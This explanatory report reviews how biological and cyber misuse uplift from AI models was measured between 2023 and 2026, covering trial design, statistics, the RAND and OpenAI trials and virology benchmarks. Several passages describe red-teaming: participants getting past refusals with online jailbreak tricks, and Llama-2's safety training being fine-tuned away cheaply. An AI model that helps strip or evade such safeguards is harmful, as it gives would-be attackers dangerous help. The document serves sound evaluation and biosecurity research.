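# Measured Biological and Cyber Uplift Across AI Model Generations, 2023–2026

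## What uplift trials and capability scores measure

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with help from an AI model than a comparable group does without it. Governments worry most about biological attacks and cyberattacks. Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions in ordinary language, write software and, in newer versions, operate a computer on their own. Since 2023, government institutes, universities, nonprofit groups and AI developers have tried to find out how much these models would help someone who meant harm.

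Researchers cannot directly test how much AI helps real attackers, who do not volunteer for studies. Instead, students or professionals take the attacker's part and write a plan, do a safe laboratory exercise or break into a simulated network. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists who had run such studies or were running one at the time. One specialist pointed out that researchers have to pick a particular route to harm, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

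### Scores, trials and declarations

A capability score, the easiest evidence to collect, is a model's result on a test it takes without a human participant. Researchers give the model questions or tasks and count its successes, and they often give human specialists the same test to set an expert baseline. Each test is narrow. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the work of the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes building each test to measure one specific capability and then combining several tests to cover a threat. The main advantage of a capability score is that anyone with access can rerun the test on the next model and get a comparable number.

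A model with a high capability score may still be of little use to a person. In *Long-Form Tasks*, written for the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short questions with one right answer test knowledge, whereas a helper must also plan and give workable instructions. They tried an intermediate method in which models wrote full instructions for a harmless feat of plant engineering, and an automatic grader marked the results against an expert's rubric. When human experts rechecked a small sample that the grader had passed, they marked down more than 70% of it. Automatic grading can therefore inflate capability scores, at least for long answers with no single correct form.

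In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that uses the model or to a control group that doesn't, then compare the two groups' results. If volunteers chose their own group, those who picked the AI might be keener or more skilled to begin with. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that medical journals use for reporting trials, explains that random assignment balances both known and unknown factors between the groups, leaving only chance differences, whose likely size statisticians can calculate.

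A trial's result depends on both the model and the people using it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its lessons from a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site that participants who are slow to learn how to get good help from a model will make it look weaker than it is. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Researchers also cannot simply rerun a trial on the next model, because they must recruit new participants, who by then may be more used to AI than the previous group.

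Large AI companies also have written policies that name levels of danger and tie safeguards to them. A threshold determination is a company's yes-or-no decision that a model has reached, or may have reached, one of these levels. The decision draws on scores and trials, but it also requires judgement because thresholds are seldom defined by a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares three companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, including one from Google DeepMind that depends on progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company has to decide what counts as substantial. A determination is good evidence of what a developer believed and did at a given date, but weaker evidence about the model.

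Organizations apply the word "uplift" to more than one of these categories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a US research institute, uses it for any rise in human performance from AI access, while AISI ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which is a gain in capability score measured without human participants.

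### What the control group has

Most misuse trials give the control group internet access, on the reasoning that an attacker without AI would have at least that. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compares AI assistance with existing resources such as the internet. Other studies allow the control group only basic search, or allow more, such as access to human experts. A small uplift over an expert adviser and a large uplift over a search engine may therefore come from equally useful models.

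The groups are also not fully separated. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that search engines now have AI built in, that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, and that participants who know each other may talk. If the model helps at all, each of these pushes the measured uplift towards zero.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group within a single study from the baseline used to compare uplift across studies or years. If researchers keep updating the baseline to include the AI tools everyone already has, each new model may add only a little, even as untrained people become able to do more and more. One of their interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A baseline fixed at the internet of some earlier year captures the total change, but it no longer reflects what people would use without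 the new model.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose 100 volunteers attempt two tasks, one hard and one easier. Half have a model and half have only the internet.

| Task | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 of 50 (2%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 6 percentage points | 4 |
| Easier | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 24 percentage points | 1.6 |

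Measured by the difference in success rates, the model helped more on the easier task, where 24 more people in every hundred succeeded, compared with 6 more on the hard task. Measured by the ratio, it helped more on the hard task, where it quadrupled the success rate. Both results are arithmetically correct. The difference counts extra successes among those who try, and the ratio gives the factor by which the number of successful people grows.

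The ratio and the difference can each mislead. With so few successes, the ratio is unstable. One more success in the control group on the hard task would have halved it, from 4 to 2, but reduced the difference only from 6 points to 4. The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. When 40% succeed unaided, no model can push the ratio above 2.5, so a ratio can shrink over the years because the people without the model got better. The difference doesn't show how rare success was without the model, so a large relative increase can look small. If the hard task were the only barrier between 1,000 would-be attackers and a weapon, a six-point difference would mean 80 successes instead of 20. CONSORT 2025 asks trialists to report both measures for yes-or-no outcomes, and adds that both doctors and lay readers tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio.

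### Why "no significant uplift" is weaker than "no uplift"

The result of any trial with a limited number of people partly reflects chance. A confidence interval is a range around the result that shows roughly which effect sizes fit the data reasonably well. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact meaning. If researchers ran many valid trials and computed a 95% interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% describes how the method performs over many trials, not the probability that any single interval contains the true effect.

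In the invented example, a standard method gives an interval of about 4 to 41 percentage points for the easier task and about −4 to 17 points for the hard task.

A significance test reduces this to a yes or no. Analysts calculate a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect and every other assumption in the analysis held. By convention, they call a result significant if the P value is 0.05 or less. By this standard, the uplift is significant on the easier task but not on the hard task, even though the success rate quadrupled only on the hard task.

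The trial does not settle whether the model helps with the hard task. Its data are consistent with the model slightly lowering the success rate or raising it by 17 percentage points. The trial lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Even if the true success rates were 2% and 8%, a trial with 50 people in each group would reach significance less than one time in three. An 80% chance would take more than 200 people in each group. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had run studies with anywhere from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and successes tend to be rare in misuse trials.

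Supporting a claim of "no uplift" requires a different kind of analysis. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes the options, including equivalence testing, in which researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger. In misuse trials, setting that threshold is the hard part because someone must decide how many extra successful attackers per hundred would be tolerable.

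Several nonsignificant results together do not show that there is no effect either. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a P value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but combined they give a P value of 0.01. The paper also shows that if two trials each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is about a one-in-three chance that only one will find it, which readers will then take for a contradiction.

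Researchers disagree about how to use significance tests. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter P value cut-off of 0.005 for new claims, and graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" in place of "significant". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which came out of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends replacing formal tests in uplift studies with a rich description of how people's behaviour changes, on the grounds that nobody currently needs a single go-or-no-go answer. That seems doubtful, since developers make yes-or-no threshold determinations, and a description of a dozen people cannot exclude a large effect. But unlike a P value, a description can show where participants got stuck and whether the model helped them continue.

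### Stepwise and smooth

A measure is stepwise if it jumps between successive models by far more than its earlier trend would predict, and smooth if it keeps to the trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, draws a similar distinction. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If scores on a test had been rising by 10 points a year and the next model, six months later, scored 30 points higher, that model would have delivered three years' worth of progress. AI Impacts admits that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement.

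The same series of models can improve smoothly on one test and in steps on another, most often because one of the tests has a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains how this happens. If the quality of a model's laboratory advice improves by the same amount with every release, but a test counts an answer as correct only above a certain quality, the reported score stays near zero for several releases, rises sharply as quality passes the mark, and then flattens near 100%. At either extreme the test cannot distinguish between models, a problem known as floor and ceiling effects. The text recommends replacing pass-or-fail marks with a continuous score wherever possible before claiming that an ability has suddenly appeared.

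*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues for fixing the baseline period in advance, because if analysts keep refitting the trend line to the newest models, it will steepen with them, and even a large cumulative acceleration may never appear as a break from the trend. Trend analysis is far easier to apply to capability scores than to uplift, because it needs several results on the same test. Uplift trials differ in their participants, tasks and control groups, and any of these differences could explain a larger effect in a later trial.

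### Why testers switch safeguards off

Refusals can also make scores jump between releases without any change in knowledge. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block certain answers. A model that refuses a virology question gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer, so the score jumps if the next release complies. Cai limits his claim about performance on one set of biology tasks to the models that did not refuse.

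Developers and government testers often use a version of the model with its refusals trained away or its filters off, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards or had a copy without any. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer who is deciding how strong the safeguards need to be also cannot start by assuming that they work.

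Such results estimate what a model can do, and an ordinary customer would usually get less help from it. In contrast, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran a trial with novices in which the models could still refuse. Its results are closer to what a member of the public would experience, but they also depend on the models' safeguards, which providers can change without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse more often after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available.

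| When | Case | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | First attack-planning trials, OpenAI's among them | Uplift over a control group, written plans |
| 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Capability score with an expert baseline |
| Models of 2025 | Scale AI's trial with novices | Uplift over a control group, biology tasks on a computer |
| Summer 2025 | Active Site's trial with novices | Uplift over a control group, real laboratory |
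| 2025 | Los Alamos pilot | Descriptive uplift study, real laboratory |
| 2025–2026 | Developers' own planning trials | Uplift, as input to threshold determinations |
| 2023–2026 | Self-contained hacking tasks and simulated networks | Capability score |
| From 2025 | People attempting cyberattacks with and without AI | Uplift over a control group |
| 2023–2026 | Developers' decisions on biological and cyber risk levels | Threshold determination |

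## The first attack-planning trials, 2023–2024

The earliest public studies of chatbots and biological weapons were demonstrations, in which people asked for dangerous advice and reported the answers. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) The class split its members without scientific training into three groups of three or four. Each group shared a computer with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and several other chatbots, and had an hour to find out how far the chatbots would help a non-scientist cause a pandemic.

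The chatbots named candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories make them and pointed to published methods. Two groups got around occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They called their method a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a novice through the whole process.

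The class had no control group doing the same work with only a search engine. This matters because, according to the paper, the chatbots pointed to the published methods an expert would have chosen. A group with only a search engine might have found them within the hour or struggled for a week.

Two of the same researchers, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, then worked with a larger group to test what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), the group recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed openly as bioterrorists seeking a historical pandemic virus and questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version kept Meta's safety training.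 Outside developers had fine-tuned the other (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer anything.

The safeguarded version rejected almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one almost always tried to help. No participant assembled all the information needed in one to three hours, although one came very close. The researchers then asked the altered model for the missing information and got all of it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers already knew which answers to look for and which to discard. Participants lacked that knowledge and lost considerable time to scientific references that the model had made up.

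Gopal and colleagues compared two conditions, but both included a model, and participants could search the web throughout. The comparison therefore shows how much help the safeguards withheld, not how much uplift a model gave over the internet. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, while the computing to train the original model cost roughly $5 million. It remained unknown whether the withheld help was worth much. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called it an open question whether current models taught such topics better than search engines did. The paper also gave reasons to expect that they might, since a chatbot can combine many sources, pitch an explanation at a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about.

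### Twelve teams and a nine-point scale

In the summer of 2023, RAND ran a randomized red-team study, in which researchers played the attacker. It published the results in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study used 12 teams of three, each ideally with a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. One team had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls LLM A, and one also had LLM B. RAND did not name either model.

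Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges scored alone, then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers explain their scores, and scored again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalises lopsided plans. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, partly because it had built its plan on mistaken biological assumptions. Its viability score was 2.37, whereas a plain average would have been 2.88.

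| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four internet-only teams (P = 0.64). No plan scored 7 or above, the range RAND labelled satisfactory. The teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operations (P = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biology (P = 0.68). With four teams in each group, both differences are weak evidence.

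RAND's scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the overall effect, which is consistent with a model that raised every plan's score by half a point. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They estimated that the trial could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a true difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large.

Differences between teams were far larger than any other effect. RAND added three teams to the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third consisted of people skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to answer despite its safeguards), and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is a little high because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which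 had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the team did well by reading the scientific literature closely, and the model contributed little.

Mouton and colleagues offered three possible reasons for finding no effect. The participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the study's design may have kept anyone from producing a workable plan, or planning such an attack may simply be very hard. They supported the third explanation by noting that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years used a biological weapon. They acknowledged that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

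The scores alone do not justify the RAND report's headline claim that planning a biological attack lay "beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models. The logs lend it some support, since the researchers found troubling answers in them but nothing that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. The researchers conclude more cautiously that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to the broader claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, on the grounds that RAND had tested only the writing of plans.

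### A hundred people and five tasks

OpenAI published its trial of GPT-4 the same month. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that also supplied two of RAND's eight judges. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants worked individually on five written tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The tasks covered stages from choosing an agent to releasing it, and each concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete route to any one weapon.

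An expert who did not know which participants had GPT-4 graded the answers against a prepared rubric, and a second expert confirmed the grades. Each answer received a score on a 10-point scale for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and another for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out). Expert participants with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 made no clear difference to the originality of the answers, the time participants took or how hard they found the work.

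The completeness gains need some caution. People with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and as OpenAI pointed out, someone working from web pages may find a detail and not write it down. Accuracy is the better guide, but a participant who missed an early step earned nothing for later ones, however good they were. Walsh noted that such a person could get about the same score as someone who found nothing correct. An average gain of 0.88 could therefore mean that most experts improved a little, or that a few got an early step right and so earned all the points for the later ones.

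OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every task, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

### How the gains became "not significant"

OpenAI compared the groups with and without GPT-4 on each of five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 92% chance that at least one would reach the usual significance cut-off of P = 0.05. To reduce the risk of such false positives, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. If the correction covered all 50, each comparison had to reach 0.001.

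That protection reduces statistical power. With 25 people in each group, a test at 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). At 0.001, the gain has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. None of OpenAI's differences met the stricter threshold, and OpenAI reported them in the main text as not statistically significant. It added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had no need to adjust, "this difference would be statistically significant".

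The footnote drew most of the criticism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, called it "extremely dubious" and thought that anyone reading the results should be worried. Analysts correct for multiple comparisons to guard against someone trying many and reporting whichever one worked. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start: whether GPT-4 made people's answers more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have answered it, with nothing to correct for. The correction is also stricter than necessary when results tend to be correlated, as they do when the same person does all five tasks.

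The critics have the stronger argument, with two reservations. First, it is unclear from the footnote whether the significant difference was for the experts, the students or both. Second, the case for a single test is strongest if the researchers chose that test before seeing the data. The correction exists to prevent selections such as picking total accuracy afterwards because it came out well. Walsh's account of the objection goes further than the footnote, implying that all the results would have been significant without the correction.

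OpenAI conceded in its own discussion that standard significance tests aim to limit false positives, while a test that serves as a tripwire for danger should put more weight on avoiding false negatives, because a missed warning does more harm than a needless one. It is odd, then, that OpenAI chose a strict correction whose main effect is to produce more false negatives. Still, OpenAI never claimed to have found no uplift. It wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", that the evidence was inconclusive, and that the version it gave the experts may increase their ability to find information about biological threats.

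Settling the statistical questions would not have shown how much the 0.88-point increase mattered. OpenAI said it was uncertain what the increase meant and called for research on how much added access to information would be dangerous.

### What refusals did to the two trials

RAND's teams used models with their public safeguards in place. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and one team said it "was hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B was more willing to discuss an attack, but its useful answers came in small pieces that users had to check. One LLM B team said it got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 teams.

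OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the ordinary version. An automated search for refusals flagged about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

Only the experts used the research-only version of the model, which makes it hard to interpret one of the trial's most quoted patterns, the larger gain among experts. They may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version answered questions that the students' version might refuse. The research-only version also differed in other ways, such as producing longer lists. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

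The contrast also partly explains why RAND's estimate was slightly negative and OpenAI's was positive. RAND tested only models with safeguards, so it measured what a determined customer could get out of a 2023 product. The results from OpenAI's expert group come closer to showing what GPT-4 could offer someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because the trials also differed in many other ways. RAND studied teams over weeks, OpenAI studied individuals over hours, and the judges scored differently. OpenAI also did not measure GPT-4's full capability, because it switched off web browsing and other tools for security reasons and a small share of the people who had GPT-4 never used it.

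### The sceptical reading

By the end of 2024 many readers thought these studies had settled the question. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest sceptical case. It reviewed the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and Anthropic's brief report of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models, published without a sample size. It concluded that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and conducting a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. A US government commission on biotechnology had reached the same view in January 2024.

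As part of their case, they stressed that none of the studies with an internet-only comparison had shown a statistically significant uplift. That is true, but two of those studies could detect only large effects and the third reported no significance test. The review does not discuss the dispute over OpenAI's correction. It also describes all the controlled studies as finding a "non-significant increase in risk", although RAND's estimate was a small decrease. By 2024, nobody had demonstrated or ruled out a meaningful uplift.

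Apart from the statistics, Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker must also get materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it, and failure at any step prevents harm. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI's researchers were also surprised by how much dangerous information a quick search could find, and they took the rarity of bioterrorism as a sign that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely bottleneck. If this argument is right, a better-written plan does not by itself show greater real-world danger, whichever model produced it.

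The argument is weaker, however, if models can help with the later steps, and Peppin and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether they can. One was OpenAI's assessment of o1, a model newer than GPT-4. OpenAI judged that o1 could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" but could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI's estimate of the help available to experts had therefore already changed before the review appeared. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of the time and warned that dismissing the possibility of future risk would be irresponsible.

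Later evidence bears most directly on the claim about information, since every controlled trial in the review used models from 2024 or earlier. It also bears on the missing link to the laboratory, which researchers began to test with novices in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety policy. The company made this forecast less than 18 months after the trial that found at most a mild uplift.

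## Biology benchmarks and the Virology Capabilities Test

The planning trials of 2023 and 2024 tested whether a model helps someone write a plan. Anyone who carried out such a plan would also need help when an experiment failed, and before 2025 nobody had published a major study of how well models could give it. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark made up of laboratory problems of this kind. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.)

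The journalist Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reports that the test's builders came from the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit), MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, and consulted virologists. In a typical question, a researcher has had a problem growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause. The questions often include an image. The builders wanted questions that nobody could answer with a search engine.

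Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the paper, said the test focuses on troubleshooting because researchers already knew that models were good at "academic style information". He wanted to find out whether they also had tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that isn't written in papers and that people learn in person from experienced colleagues. He said some past attempts to make a biological weapon failed partly because the people involved couldn't get the right expertise.

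For the headline scores, a test-taker earns the mark on a question only by selecting every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. A virologist who identifies the real fault but also selects one incorrect statement scores zero. This lowers everyone's scores, so a model that scores 40% may still give partly useful advice on many of the questions it fails.

Because virology is too broad for a single exam to be fair to every virologist, Götting and colleagues tested each one on questions from their self-declared areas of expertise. Participants could also use the internet, according to Ho and Berg's 2025 review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored 43.8%. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on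 the questions that person had answered.

Written questions favour the model because they don't let virologists examine the cells, talk to a colleague or run a second experiment, as they normally would to find out why an experiment failed. The virologists' low average may also reflect where they trained. If each laboratory passes on its own tricks, a specialist's score depends partly on having trained in the right place, while a model is trained on text from nearly everywhere. Neither point fully explains a score twice as high, but both are reasons not to read the 94% as a ranking of who would do better in the laboratory.

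### How the scores rose

Chow's article appeared with the news about o3, but models had passed the virologists at least ten months earlier.

| Model released | Model | VCT score | Lead over the virologists' 22.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 4.8 points |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 33.6% | 11.5 points |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 15.5 points |
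| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 21.7 points |

The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7 points higher than the first, released four months earlier. At that rate, a model released in April 2025 would have scored a little over 43%, almost exactly what o3 did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a few points below the same trend. OpenAI's models improved more slowly for a time, with a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 scoring almost 10 points above GPT-4o, which was nine months older. Four scores from three developers are weak evidence for a trend, but none of them looks like a jump. Even compared only with Gemini's record from a few weeks before, o3 was about three months ahead of that rate of improvement.

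The series starts too late to show when the first model overtook the virologists. According to Chow, virtually every model that Götting and colleagues tested had outscored the virologists. The test's publication date is therefore when people found out, not when it happened.

Other biology benchmarks go back further. Lenni Justen compared the scores of successive models in a 2025 paper, and Ho and Berg combined his figures with developers' own results in a chart covering textbook biology, graduate-level science questions, questions about research papers and practical tasks such as planning how to join pieces of DNA. On most of these benchmarks, models scored below human experts in early 2023. By mid-2025 they scored clearly above the experts and, on most benchmarks, close to a perfect score. The main exception was VCT, on which models still scored less than half the marks.

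### AISI's question sets

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It uses two general question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI keeps its questions private, which makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set.

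AISI reports models' results relative to those baselines. In 2022 the models scored about 40% below the biology experts, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them. With a baseline of 38%, that is a rise from roughly 23% to 61% of the marks. A model first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024, and AISI describes the improvement since then as continuous. Its charts rise in steps only because they plot the best score so far, which stays flat until a model sets a new record.

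Some of the questions concern troubleshooting. Models first outperformed the experts on these in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that AISI tested could do so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Since the experts scored 44% on the biology questions, that is about 84%, which leaves little room for later models to show improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also ahead of the virologists on VCT by mid-2024. Two groups using different questions and different experts therefore found models ahead on written troubleshooting by about the same date, which is better evidence than either score alone.

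AISI also tested whether models could write a whole protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An automatic judge scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant at least one essential component was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI then had people carry out some of them in a laboratory to check the scores. This check is important because automatic grading had been too generous in the pilot by Pencharz and colleagues. The pass mark of 5 could also make steady progress look sudden.

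AISI's biology results came closest to a jump on troubleshooting questions with images. AISI wrote these questions about problems that a beginner meets when following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Until shortly before AISI's report, models gave far worse advice on these problems than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could. In mid-2025, models beat the experts for the first time. AISI doesn't report how much of that change came with a single release, so the improvement may have come all at once or rapidly over several models.

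Models beat specialists on VCT, which also includes images, a year before they beat them on a beginner's problems. The human scores suggest why. On AISI's three groups of image questions, the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%, two to three times the virologists' average on VCT. Competent scientists are more likely to get ordinary problems right, so a model needs a higher score to beat them.

### Tests closer to laboratory work

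Developers also use ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can spot errors introduced into published protocols. It is part of LAB-Bench, a large collection of multiple-choice questions that the research organisation FutureHouse wrote to find out whether models could be useful assistants in biology. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered that models had largely reached LAB-Bench's ceiling.

OpenAI uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answer instead of picking one from a list. This version is probably harder, because a model that can recognise the right correction among several may still fail to produce it.

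OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI is treating the model as "High capability on biology" and deploying it with the corresponding safeguards, as it had with other recent models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, read the card's biology results as little improvement on GPT-5.2, which he thought unsurprising for a coding model. When a series includes such releases, its biology scores will have flat stretches that are weak evidence about progress in biology.

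In March 2026, OpenAI ran four biology tests on GPT-5.4, ProtocolQA and three that concerned troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. By then, researchers elsewhere were moving on to testing agents, which are models that use software and carry out a task over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has three agent tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments that will join together. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did better when they could draw on published methods than when the task needed new reasoning. The researchers also ran scripts written by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three experiments.

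That weakness in new reasoning showed more clearly in September 2026 in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. For each of 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to say what to do next. The researchers graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

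The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This is useful evidence about where the difficulty lies, but it has limits. Each agent tried each task once, and the 95% interval for Astra is 34% to 48%. The marking also assumes that the laboratory made the right choice, so an agent with a different but sensible plan would lose marks. Reilly and colleagues say that only human experts do this reliably today, but they report no expert score for comparison.

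OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026) criticised many existing evaluations for covering narrow fields or isolated skills. In November, its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas scientists work every day with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fell short in places. Nineteen months earlier, o3 had beaten nearly all the virologists on much more obscure problems.

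| Test | Expert score | When a model passed the experts | Latest public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61%, best model of 2025 |
| VCT | 22.1% | June 2024 or earlier | 43.8%, o3, April 2025 |
| AISI troubleshooting, text (biology) | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 84%, best model of 2025 |
| AISI troubleshooting, images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three task groups | Mid-2025 | Above the experts, 2025 |
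| LabBench (Gamow Labs) | None | Unknown | 40.8%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

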